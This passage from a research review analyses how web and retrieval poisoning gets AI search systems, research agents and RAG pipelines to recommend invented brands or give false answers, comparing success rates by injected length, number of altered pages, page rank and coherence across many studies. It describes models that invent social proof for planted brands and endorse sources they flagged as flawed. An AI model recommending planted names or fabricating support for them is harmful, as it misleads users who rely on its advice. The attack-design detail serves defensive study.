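In FORGE, writing out a chain of reasoning before answering made two open models more susceptible to invented brands. FORGE ran both models on all 225 questions with reasoning switched on and again with it switched off.

| Model | Fooled rate with reasoning | Fooled rate without reasoning | Invented brand only with reasoning | Invented brand only without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
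| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 38.7% | 53 questions | 12 questions |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.4% | 71.6% | 29 questions | 9 questions |

Each model served as its own comparison, so differences in size or training between models can't explain the result. The splits of 53 to 12 and 29 to 9 are also unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the effect is less certain. The same two models also wrote out their reasoning in the main experiment, apparently under the same settings, but their fooled rates there were only 45.8% and 73.3%. With those figures in place of the table's, reasoning would add 7 points for Qwen and less than 2 for GLM. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the claim that reasoning gave these two models no protection is safer than the claim that it adds 18 points.

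A second analysis seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers measured the reasoning behind each of the 1,350 answers from the six open models and sorted the answers by what happened to the invented name.

| Outcome | Answers | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Name appears nowhere | 340 | 1,312 characters |
| Name appears, but the answer doesn't recommend it | 307 | 7,983 characters |
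| Answer recommends it | 703 | 1,360 characters |

A model's reasoning was about six times as long when it considered the brand but left it out. The researchers conclude that a model detects the fake brand only if it examines it at length.

A model may also mention an invented brand and leave it out of its recommendations without identifying it as fake. Long reasoning that works through all ten pages is likely to mention every brand on them, even if the model simply ranks five others higher. Such an answer would still count as noticing and rejecting the fake. The comparison also pools six different models. In the paired test, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about five times as much reasoning as GLM-4.6V-Flash and recommended invented brands much less often. Some of the sixfold difference may therefore come from differences between models.

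The two findings are compatible. The paired test compares answers to the same question with and without reasoning, while the second analysis compares different answers that all involved reasoning. Reasoning could make a model engage more with the pages and raise the average rate, even if the longest reasoning tends to end in rejection. But neither result shows that making a model reason for longer would protect it. Of the two models in the paired test, the one that reasoned longer had the larger increase.

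Other research suggests that a model can notice a flaw in a source and still endorse it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested models on a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, one of them backed by impossible statistics. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed that source alone, it identified the flaw every time. When it had to weigh all four sources in the same business scenario, it questioned the statistics in 29.4% of its reasoning texts and still endorsed the source in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 raised doubts less often, and when it did, it still endorsed the source 65% of the time.

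FORGE's figures are compatible with this. The invented name appeared in 1,010 of the open models' outputs, and 703 of those recommended it. The researchers selected the long-reasoning group by its outcome, which is part of the reason it appears to show that scrutiny works.

The harm from reasoning also fits a broader pattern, in which reasoning seems to help a model less when the material it reasons about is bad. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) measured accuracy on questions that came with helpful, irrelevant or misleading information. With no added information, reasoning raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and by 13.0 for Tencent's Hunyuan. With misleading information, Qwen's gain shrank to 2 or 3 points, and Hunyuan sometimes did worse with reasoning than without it.

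### Reasons that nobody wrote

Models that recommended an invented brand often added their own arguments for it. One question asked for screen protectors, and the three altered pages named an invented brand called Langyu. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both supported it with claims that were not on those pages. Claude ranked it second and said that technical communities such as V2EX, a Chinese forum, often recommended it and that drop tests had shown the product could survive repeated falls. DeepSeek ranked it first and said that review sites and user forums often named it as a top choice.

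"Invented social proof" is the researchers' term for false evidence that other people approve of a product. Fourteen phrases of this kind appeared 1.5 to 11 times as often in answers that recommended the invented brand as in answers that didn't. Hedging phrases were less common in answers that recommended the brand.

The examples show that models can add false support, but not that they do so especially for invented brands. In the same answers, Claude called a real brand a leader in sales and reputation, and DeepSeek wrote that users recommended another real brand as cheap and good. This may be how the models write shopping advice in general. The phrase count compares whole answers, so it can't separate praise for the invented brand from praise for the other brands on the list. The categories with high fooled rates, such as restaurants, are also ones where people tend to talk about reputation.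 Some of the claims may also have come from the other seven pages, where they described real products.

Whatever the cause, the effect on readers could be serious, because the model supplies reasons for choosing a planted name that its promoter never had to write. Co-STORM did something similar when it reported that dissatisfied users of a real compound had switched to an invented one.

### Why these rates differ from those for an added sentence

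FORGE's 42.7% average falls within the 38% to 51% range that Zhang and colleagues reported for their injected sentence. The match is a coincidence, because the two experiments changed the evidence in different ways.

Replacing a real brand's name with an invented one promotes the invented brand and removes a competitor from the page. Suppose the top three pages about kettles each favor a different make, and a model would normally recommend all three. If Quennby replaces the favored make on each page, those makes may have no page left that supports them. Their places on the list open up, and Quennby has the combined evidence of all three pages. If someone instead adds a comment about Quennby to one page, the three makes keep their support, and Quennby has to compete with them.

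FORGE tested adding a paragraph that named the invented brand to each of the top three pages, leaving the real brands in place, on a subset of 75 questions. The average fooled rate was 25%, compared with 38% for replacement on the same questions. Removing the competitor probably explains part of this gap, but the added paragraph also named the invented brand in only one part of each page, while replacement put the name wherever the real brand had been. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the invented brand more often after an added paragraph than after replacement.

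The experiments also measure different outcomes. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani (2026) added a single mention of an invented brand to an ordinary article. The brand appeared in up to 62.7% of answers overall, and in up to 75.9% when the search had returned the passage that named it. The 75.9% figure is higher than any model's overall rate in FORGE's main experiment, even though the change to the text was much smaller. But it is the highest result from several combinations of models and questions, and it counts any mention of the brand.

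| | FORGE | Sentence added for research agents | Mention added to an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the pages | New name for the main brand on three pages | About 13 extra words in one page's snippet | One mention of the brand |
| Real competitors | Main brand removed from each altered page | All remain | All remain |
| Exposure | Certain | Depends on a live search | Depends on a search of a fixed collection |
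| Outcome counted | Name in the answer, nearly always as a recommendation | Any mention | Any mention |
| Rate given exposure | 13–74% | 38–51% | Up to 76% |

Measuring how much removing a competitor matters would require testing the same models on the same questions with two versions of a page. Both versions would name the invented brand equally often and differ only in whether the real brand stays on the page.

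## How many words, what share of the context and how many pages

In one experiment, two research agents named an invented service in 89% to 100% of the runs in which they saw a search snippet with about 20 added words. The result comes from one topic and few runs, and the published experiments don't establish a number of words that works in general. The amount of text an attack takes can also be measured by the number of pages that carry the name and by the text's share of what the model reads, since the same 20 words can be half of that or a thousandth.

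### Passages of 8 to 131 words

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of text length on their Comcast topic, a set of 33 questions about how to cancel the service or reach customer support. They started with promotional texts of about 131 words and had GPT-4o-mini write six shorter versions that kept the invented name and the main claim. In simulation, they then added one version at a time to one page's snippet. All percentages in the table are conditional rates.

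| Median words added | Mention: Co-STORM | Mention: STORM | Mention: OmniThink | Citation: Co-STORM | Citation: STORM | Citation: OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 42.9% | 25.0% | 100.0% | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| 13 | 72.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| 18 | 78.6% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 75.0% |
| 26 | 100.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 87.5% |
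| 35 | 94.7% | 91.3% | 37.5% | 100.0% | 91.3% | 75.0% |
| 131 | 100.0% | 76.2% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 85.7% | 75.0% |

With 8 added words, the agents cited the page in 62.5% to 100% of exposed runs but named the service in only 15% to 43%. With 21 words, Co-STORM named it every time and STORM 89% of the time, while OmniThink showed no clear trend across lengths. Zhang and colleagues conclude that citations are easy to get and that mentions take more text. They think 8 words are too few for the model to build a coherent recommendation. They attribute OmniThink's result to the step that selects text for each section, since adding words to a passage doesn't help if the agent leaves it out.

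The citation figures are weak evidence of the added words' effect, because the snippet's original text was present at every length. The experiment didn't include a test with zero added words, which would have shown how often the agents cite the page anyway.

Each mention rate appears to come from only roughly 8 to 23 exposed runs. Zhang and colleagues don't report these counts, but they can be inferred from the percentages. A rate of 15.4% fits 2 mentions in 13 runs, and every OmniThink figure is a multiple of 12.5%, which fits eight runs. With eight runs, OmniThink's full range of 25% to 50% would mean mentions in two to four reports.

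A Wilson interval shows how much such small samples can support. It gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share p in n runs:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Co-STORM was mentioned in 2 of 13 runs with the 8-word version, which gives (0.302 ± 0.246) / 1.296, or about 4% to 42%. It was mentioned in 13 of 18 runs with the 13-word version, which gives (0.829 ± 0.233) / 1.213, or about 49% to 88%. The ranges don't overlap, so the 13-word version very probably worked better than the 8-word one in this experiment.

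The evidence is much thinner beyond 13 words. At 18 words, 11 mentions in 14 runs are compatible with a true rate from 52% to 92%. The number of runs behind a rate of 100% can't be recovered, but even 15 mentions in 15 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 80%, so we can't tell from these data whether Co-STORM's rate levels off at 13 words, at 21 or somewhere else. STORM's rate fell from 89% at 21 words to 64% at 26, then rose to 91% at 35. There's no obvious reason why five extra words would lower the rate, so swings of this size probably come from chance or from the wording, which changed with every version.

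Zhang and colleagues also added about 13 words to one page on the Comcast topic in their main experiment, which provides a partial check. Co-STORM named the service in 41% of exposed runs in that experiment, compared with 72% in the length experiment. The rates were 43.5% and 66.7% for STORM, and 61.5% and 50% for OmniThink. Co-STORM's 41% is consistent with 7 mentions in 17 runs, which gives an interval of about 22% to 64%. This overlaps the interval for 13 words in the length experiment, so chance could explain the difference. It also overlaps the interval for 8 words, so the advantage of the longer sentence seems much less certain.

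Topic may matter more than these differences in length, since Co-STORM's conditional mention rate in the main experiment ranged from 14% to 89% across topics. A length test on another topic might well have produced a different curve.

The length of the added text and its share of the result also rose together in this test. The typical snippet had 24 words of its own, so 8 added words made up a quarter of the result, 21 words nearly half and 131 words about 85%. The last row of the table is useful as a comparison, but no ordinary search snippet runs to 155 words.

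### Length in other experiments

Studies of closed-corpus poisoning have found different relationships between length and success. Zou and colleagues varied the length of the part of each PoisonedRAG passage that states the false answer, and success rates stayed about the same on all three test sets. But nearly all the text the model received was injected, so even a short passage had almost no genuine text to compete with, and the test was unlikely to show a benefit from extra words.

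A test with a single passage per question is more informative. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short false passages and measured the attack's success under different length limits. Success levelled off at a limit of 40 tokens, or about 32 words. The attacked system split documents into 128-token chunks and gave its own model the three best matches.

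Longer passages did worse in that system. On questions about Harry Potter, with Llama 3 8B answering, Confundo's passages averaged 31 words and succeeded 88% of the time, while AuthChain's averaged 115 words and succeeded 54% of the time. The two methods differ in far more than length. But 115 words is about 150 tokens, so a typical AuthChain passage doesn't fit into one 128-token chunk. Hu and colleagues identify such splitting as a main reason earlier attacks are less effective in realistic systems, because each chunk then contains only part of the argument.

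Lu and colleagues found the opposite tendency for ToxicRAG when they tested limits of 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 words. Some of the short limits gave lower success rates, and the highest rates fell between 150 and 250 words. This is likely because the passage has to state the old answer, describe invented events and name up to 15 supposed authorities, which barely fits in 50 words. Each rate comes from a single run with Llama 3 8B, and two ToxicRAG runs with the same stated settings differed by 17 points. Lu and colleagues also note that a longer passage gets a different embedding, so part of any effect could come from retrieval.

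Some of the lengths in this literature are settings that researchers chose. *One Shot Dominance* limits the main text of an AuthChain passage to 100 words and the statement from an authority to 30. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, uses a length setting of 30 for its rewritten passages. These settings aren't evidence that a shorter passage would fail.

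FORGE offers a rough comparison on leading models from 2026. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, the researchers either added a promotional paragraph of 120 to 180 Chinese characters to the middle of each of the top three pages or replaced the text of those pages with articles of 500 to 700 characters. Each of the twelve models answered 75 questions per version.

| Model | Added paragraph | Replacement article |
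|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 99% |
| Average of all twelve | 25% | 78% |

This 53-point gap can't be attributed to length alone, because the articles also removed the real brands from the pages and had new titles and addresses. The researchers leave controlling for such differences to future work.

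The models in the first column can still be compared, because they all read paragraphs of the same length. GPT-5.4 named the invented brand in none of its 75 answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 68%. The amount of text that gets a brand named often by one model can therefore have no visible effect on another.

These experiments don't establish a universal word threshold. In a system with small chunks, success with a false answer levelled off at about 32 words, while a story featuring several authorities did best at 150 words or more. The sentence of about 20 words that worked so well on the Comcast topic needed to include only a name and one claim, and it appeared next to a snippet of similar length.

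### A passage at the end of a full thread

A sentence that fills half a snippet could easily have little effect in a long page. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fetched complete Reddit threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of each. The median thread had about 1,000 words. They altered up to three pages per topic, so this test differs from their main experiment in both the number of pages altered and the length of the text.

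| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected share of all retrieved text | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Exposure | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Citation, given exposure | 100.0% | 55.2% | 75.7% |
| Mention, given exposure | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Mention, all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

The paper's detailed results show that the 30% to 53% in this test are conditional mention rates with three target pages. The abstract describes them as citation rates for an attack on an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums.

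Injected text can clearly influence a report even when it makes up less than 1% of what the agent retrieved. Zhang and colleagues say this happens because none of the three agents filters text within a page, so the injected passage enters the context with the rest of the thread.

The passage can make up a much larger share of the text the model reads at a given step than of all the retrieved text. It made up about 11% of a typical altered thread. But 130 words is roughly 800 characters, enough to fill most of one of OmniThink's 1,000-character pieces. A model that writes a section from three such pieces would get perhaps a quarter of its material from the passage.

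Full threads weakened the attack more than the researchers' own comparison suggests. That comparison uses the snippet test with one altered page, and shows little change for Co-STORM and modest decreases for the other two systems. The snippet test with three altered pages is a closer match. From that test to the full threads, the conditional mention rate fell from 61.9% to 52.5% in Co-STORM, from 52.4% to 40.6% in STORM and from 41.7% to 29.7% in OmniThink, even though the passage was ten times as long. The samples are small, apparently 40 exposed runs for Co-STORM and 37 for OmniThink, judging by the percentages. None of the three decreases would be convincing alone, but the rate fell in all three systems.

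The mention rate across all runs fell further because exposure also fell. Co-STORM's rate dropped from 40.9% to 18.8%, STORM's from 45.8% to 30.7% and OmniThink's from 32.8% to 18.3%. The paper doesn't explain the lower exposure. In Co-STORM, the limit of 1,000 words per turn may have cut off the end of many threads, where the passage was. If so, a comment nearer the top would have been mentioned more often at the same share.

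Share of the context also poorly predicts differences in mention rate between agents. In the snippet test with one altered page, the injected words made up 0.1% of the text Co-STORM retrieved and 3.1% of the text OmniThink retrieved, but Co-STORM had the higher conditional mention rate.

Closed collections allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can control what the model receives. Zou and colleagues gave the model five passages per question and varied how many were injected.

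| Injected passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 99–100% | 99% |

The first false passage had the largest effect. With one false passage and four others, the model gave the attacker's answer about half the time, and it took four more false passages to gain the other half. A false claim can therefore succeed without a majority of the context, although a majority helps a great deal.

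A larger share of true text may do much less against a false claim backed by an authority than against a plain one. When *One Shot Dominance* raised the share of true documents in a mixed set from half to three-quarters, GPT-3.5's rate of adopting false claims fell from 37.6% to 7.6% for plain claims, but only from 71.7% to 47.0% for those backed by an authority. GPT-4o's rate fell to 2.5% for plain claims, but it still adopted nearly half of those backed by an authority.

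### One page, three pages or a whole forum

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of altered pages while keeping the sentence at about 13 words. They altered one recurring page per topic, then three, then every page the search returned from the forum that recurred most often, such as a single subreddit.

| | One page | Three pages | Whole forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM: exposure | 60.6% | 66.1% | 66.7% |
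| Co-STORM: mention, all runs | 30.7% | 40.9% | 40.7% |
| STORM: exposure | 76.2% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| STORM: mention, all runs | 37.1% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink: exposure | 57.4% | 78.7% | 86.4% |
| OmniThink: mention, all runs | 21.7% | 32.8% | 20.0% |

Altering three pages produced only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many mentions as altering one. An agent that has already retrieved the first page gains little exposure from the second. Altering a whole forum brought Co-STORM no further mentions, and OmniThink named the product less often than it did with a single altered page. OmniThink found altered pages in 86.4% of runs, but the share of those runs in which it named the product fell to 23.1%. Perhaps many of the extra threads fitted the question poorly, so the agent passed over them when choosing text for its sections.

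FORGE measures something different, because its pages are always in the model's context. In one test, the researchers replaced the main brand with an invented one on a single page out of ten, and repeated this for every rank. The test used six open models and 45 questions about electronics and home appliances. When the first-ranked page was altered, the two most susceptible models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral 3 8B, named the invented brand in 27% of answers. When a lower-ranked page was altered instead, all six models named it in an average of 1% to 4% of answers.

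*One Polluted Page Is Enough* presents these two figures side by side, which exaggerates the drop, because one describes the two weakest models and the other describes all six. The six-model average at the first rank was about 13%. At the third rank, GLM-4.6V-Flash still named the brand in 13% of answers and Ministral in 11%. But one altered page at the top of the list misled Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in only one of 45 answers each.

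The test can't fully separate the effect of a page's position from the effect of its content, because each rank held a different page. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that the first page dominates the recommendation, but that page may have been the most relevant one, with a main brand that the models would have recommended from any position. Chen and Koudas rotated the same sources through every position and found a moderate advantage for the first place in ChatGPT's citations and almost none in Gemini's. They measured citations rather than recommendations, but their finding is a reason not to attribute the whole drop to position.

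Altering more pages had a strong effect. The researchers used the same six models and 45 questions and altered between one and ten of the pages. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Altered pages out of ten | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ministral 3 8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2% | 9% | 27% | 13% |
| 2 | 9% | 11% | 24% | 49% | 25% |
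| 3 | 20% | 22% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 27% | 38% | 44% | 78% | 50% |
| 7 | 36% | 62% | 40% | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 44% | 80% | 73% | 98% | 78% |

Altering three pages at once had a larger effect than the separate effects added together. When the researchers altered one page at a time, the average rates were about 13% for the first page, 2% for the second and 4% for the third, which add up to 19%. When they altered all three, the average was 36%. The combined rate was higher than the sum for all six models. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-9B, which had separate rates of 2%, 0% and 0% and a combined rate of 22%.

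One explanation is that models give more weight to a name that several pages support, as *One Shot Dominance* argues for factual answers. Another is that each replacement removes a real competitor from the page. Adding the name to more pages without removing anything would distinguish between these explanations, but the page-count test used only replacement.

Even with all ten pages altered, Qwen3.6-27B named the invented brand in only 44% of answers. Pages that compare products still mention other brands after the main one is gone, and the model has its own knowledge of electronics. A single altered page might have more effect on answers about restaurants, where FORGE's rates were highest, but the page-count and rank tests didn't cover restaurants or any of the closed models.

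In closed collections, adding more injected documents has usually brought smaller gains. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack on biomedical questions in which the attacker doesn't know the questions in advance. Going from one injected document to five raised its success rate from 78% to 90% when it targeted a single fact, and from 47% to 54% when it targeted a whole document. Hu and colleagues found that one passage was enough for a high success rate and that more passages raised it only marginally. A separate team, also named Zhang and colleagues, tested InceptionRAG, whose passages work in pairs. With a single pair, they measured success rates above 91% on Natural Questions and 92% on HotpotQA. Extra passages made a clear difference only on MS-MARCO, where retrieval was harder.

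High starting rates explain part of this, since an attack that succeeds nine times in ten has little room to improve. They don't explain why, in MIRAGE, four more documents raised a 47% rate by only 7 points. In the test by Zou and colleagues, each additional false passage was certain to reach the model, whereas in MIRAGE the attacker only adds documents to the collection, and documents the search doesn't return can't affect the answer.

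## Whether the injected text has to be coherent

It is still unclear whether an injected passage has to be coherent to get a brand recommended, because the experiments on recommendations never varied coherence while keeping length fixed. Attacks on factual questions offer some evidence. On four OpenAI models, loosely joined fragments worked about as well as connected prose, but random text almost never produced the attacker's answer.

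### Four meanings of coherence

People use "coherent" for at least four properties of a passage. The first is grammatical fluency, which means that the words form normal sentences. Researchers often estimate fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts each next word poorly. The second is coherence within the passage, where the sentences connect and support one point. The third is fit with the surrounding page, where the passage belongs in the discussion around it. The fourth is relevance to the user's question.

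A passage can have some of these properties without the others. A paragraph about Quennby's warranty can be fluent and coherent but fit poorly in a thread about limescale and be no help to someone who wants to descale a kettle. A string of keywords about kettles and hard water is neither fluent nor coherent, yet a search engine may treat it as relevant.

Retrieval depends mainly on relevance, and nonsensical text can score well on it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests an older attack that optimizes random text until its embedding resembles the question's. The search returned this text for 99% to 100% of questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 1% to 10% of the time. The text didn't state that answer, so the low rate doesn't show how a model would treat a garbled passage that did.

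### The explanation for very short passages

When Zhang and colleagues added only 8 words to a snippet, the agents usually cited the page but seldom named the invented service. The researchers attribute this to the added text being too terse for the model to generate a coherent recommendation. "Coherent" here describes the model's output, not the injected text.

This explanation is a conjecture, because none of the shortened versions was deliberately disjointed. They also gave fewer details about the service and took up less of the snippet, and either difference could explain the low mention rate.

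One of the study's examples suggests that a model can recommend something based on very little text. The researchers added 12 words promoting an invented Mexican restaurant to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended", although the added sentence didn't mention anyone else's opinion. A service for cancelling Comcast probably needs more explanation than a restaurant, which may need only a name and a type of food.

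Zhang and colleagues also suggest that an unfamiliar name succeeds more often when it fits the discussion, but this is untested too. They base it on a comparison between topics, which differ in many ways besides how well the invented name fits.

### A test that would separate coherence from length

A direct test would use several versions of a passage with the same name, claims, number of words, host page and position. Only the connections between the sentences would differ. The effect of coherence would then be the difference between two conditional rates:

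Effect of coherence = Pr(mention | exposure, connected text) − Pr(mention | exposure, disjointed text)

Researchers would need to measure this effect for both short and long passages. If the amount of text is what mainly matters, long passages should do better than short ones even when they are disjointed. If the text has to be connected, adding words should help much less when the sentences are disjointed.

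Rearranging a passage can also change its embedding, so the experimenters would have to make sure both versions reach the model that writes the answer. Otherwise, an agent such as OmniThink might drop the disjointed version when it selects text, and the result would reflect relevance rather than coherence. The test would also need far more runs than the length experiment had. Distinguishing a mention rate of 50% from one of 70% takes about 93 exposed runs per version for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

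*Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) comes close to testing whether coherence matters. It compares repeating a direct statement two or three times with adding paraphrases or indirect evidence to reach two or three sentences, and it controls the length of the generated evidence. This helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of amount, but the study doesn't test deliberately disjointed text, and its questions are factual rather than requests for recommendations.

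### Joined fragments and connected prose

CorruptRAG, the single-passage attack that presents the correct answer as outdated, allows a partial comparison because it has two versions. The direct version joins the question, the correct answer and the attacker's answer with stock phrases. In the other, a language model rewrites the same material as connected prose. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested both on 100 questions per dataset, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

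| Range across four models | Joined fragments | Connected prose |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 89–97% | 85–95% |
| HotpotQA | 84–98% | 89–97% |
| MS-MARCO | 85–94% | 86–96% |

Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average success rate was 91.6% for fragments and 91.9% for prose. Fragments did better in seven of the twelve. Connected prose therefore gave no overall advantage on these models when the attacker knew the question.

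Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found a large advantage for the prose version on small Llama and Qwen models. Larger models may be better at piecing fragments together, but the two studies also used very different collections.

The fragments were also readable statements on one subject, so the comparison is between choppy and smooth writing and provides little evidence about text that a person couldn't follow.

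A further test in *Practical Poisoning Attacks* reversed the order of the passage's two parts, one for retrieval and the other for the false answer, without changing the words. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the success rate of the fragments from 97% to 78% on Natural Questions, and of the prose from 95% to 87%. The search returned the passages equally often in either order, so the change affected how the model used them. On MS-MARCO, the fragments fell from 92% to 75%, while the prose stayed at 96%. Arrangement can therefore matter even when the length is fixed, and connected prose seems to depend on it less. But reversing the parts also changes which one comes last, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of coherence.

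The paper's main argument for prose is that fragments carry over poorly to related questions. In its example, an attacker wants the system to say that we live in the 19th century. With the fragments, the system gives that answer when asked which century we live in, but still says "no" when asked whether we live in the 19th. The researchers designed the prose version to overcome this limit, but they give no success rates for related questions, so the claim rests on a single example. Better carry-over would matter a good deal for web-content pollution, where nobody knows the user's question in advance.

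### A swapped name, an added paragraph and a new article

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* used its FORGE benchmark to compare three ways of promoting an invented brand on the top three pages. All twelve models answered the same 75 questions for each method.

| | Swapped name | Added paragraph | Replacement article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the page | Original text with the main brand renamed | Original text plus a promotional paragraph | A new review of the invented brand |
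| Main real brand | Removed | Still present | Removed |
| Average fooled rate | 38% | 25% | 78% |

Coherence could explain this order. The article is about the invented brand throughout, and a page with a swapped name reads almost as it did before, but the added paragraph interrupts a page about other products.

The researchers suggest instead that the real brands still on the page make the model more likely to recommend them. They acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from that of the paragraph mentioning the invented name fewer times, and they propose a test that keeps the real brands and adds as much promotional text as the article contains.

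A paragraph that interrupts the page misled two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, more often than the name swap did, so the interruption evidently does little to keep them from being misled.

The replacement articles misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 24% of the time, while the swapped names misled it 47% of the time. It was the only model that the articles misled less often than the swapped names. The researchers think it may filter out articles written in a synthetic style. If so, polished writing can count against a passage, but they didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues found that their injected snippets were slightly more fluent than real posts, so a model could in principle treat unusual fluency as a warning sign.

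### What models find convincing

Earlier research on false evidence suggested that coherence matters a great deal. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of contradicting what a model remembers. The first, introduced by Longpre and colleagues in 2021, replaced the correct name in a passage with a random name of the same type. The second used a language model to write a new passage supporting the false answer. The models tended to keep their original answer after a name swap but readily accepted the newly written passages.

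Swapping a name can make a passage contradict itself. If "Lima" replaces "Paris" in a paragraph about the capital of France, the paragraph still mentions the Seine and the Louvre. FORGE's swaps probably caused fewer contradictions, since a kettle's specifications could belong to any brand and a model has learned nothing about an invented one. This may be why the swaps worked.

The comparison doesn't isolate coherence, because a newly written passage can also support the false answer more directly. Xie and colleagues' reasoning is also partly circular, because they take the models' acceptance of the new passages as a sign that those passages are more coherent.

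In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models, including GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2, conflicting paragraphs on yes-or-no questions and told them to use only that text. Relevance to the question strongly affected which paragraph's answer the models gave, while stylistic features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. *One Shot Dominance* later found that citing an authority made GPT-4o much more likely to adopt a false answer, so the result about references may not hold for every task.

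*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) tested a simpler kind of relevance, whether a text named the person or thing in the question. Across 122 types of question, texts that did changed the models' answers more than texts that didn't. The difference was statistically significant for 95% to 100% of open-ended questions and 83% to 100% of closed ones, depending on the model, and tended to grow with model size.

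The coherence and relevance of injected text may matter more than its truth. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* cites *Beyond Factuality*, a 2023 paper by Chen, Deng and colleagues, as finding that when language models generate background text for other tasks, success on those tasks is more closely related to the text's relevance and coherence than to its factual accuracy.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that giving a model only part of the correct evidence raised its confidence slightly, whereas irrelevant evidence lowered it on all but one of the measures. A terse passage might therefore have some influence if it is relevant. But the experiment measured confidence in factual answers, and higher confidence may not lead a model to recommend an entity.

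A more recent experiment found a contrast much like the one in Xie and colleagues' study, although it wasn't a replication. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, gave six models one document at a time and asked whether a medical treatment works. The table gives the share of correct answers to 27 general health questions, asked in neutral wording.

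| Document supplied | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Accurate page | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Real misleading page | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Machine paraphrase of a misleading page | 62.9% | 57.7% |
| Accurate page with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% |
| False document written from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% |

False documents written from scratch misled the models far more than edited pages did. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this to more fluent phrasing and broader coverage of the topic, but they didn't vary either one separately. Relevance is at least as plausible an explanation, because the model that wrote these documents was given the question and the wrong answer.

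The paraphrases are also evidence against fluency as the main cause. A language model's paraphrase of a misleading page should be at least as fluent as the original, yet GPT-4.1 answered correctly 62.9% of the time with the paraphrases and 37.7% with the originals. Paraphrasing may have softened the false claims.

Prior knowledge again made a difference. GPT-5 still answered 31.1% of questions about COVID-19 correctly after reading a false document written from scratch. The researchers suspect that developers trained the models more carefully on that subject.

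### Passages with individual words replaced

Attacks that replace individual words show that text can become less coherent and still damage an answer. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used four small open models to alter Wikipedia passages without access to the retriever, replacing up to 20% of the tokens. GPT-4o then answered 100 questions per dataset from the retrieved text.

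| Exactly correct answers from GPT-4o | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ordinary retrieval | 82% | 97% | 92% |
| Without retrieval | 67% | 94% | 70% |
| With altered passages | 45–68% | 56–78% | 7–48% |

In all but one case, GPT-4o did worse with the altered passages than with no passages, so the altered passages must have misled it, not just failed to provide the answer.

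Most of the altered text was far from gibberish. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 52% to 60% of the altered passages had higher perplexity than the average original, which isn't very unusual because many originals are above that average too. The share was 82% on PopQA, where the passages were clearly less fluent and the attack also did the most damage.

Li and colleagues then raised the limit on replaced tokens in steps, up to 80%. GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers as the limit rose, but the passages also drifted further from their original meaning and became harder to retrieve. Disjointed text can therefore work if the pipeline still retrieves it. This is weak evidence about recommendations, because the attack succeeds whenever GPT-4o fails to give the right answer, while someone promoting Quennby needs the answer to contain that name.

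## What happened in tests on the live web

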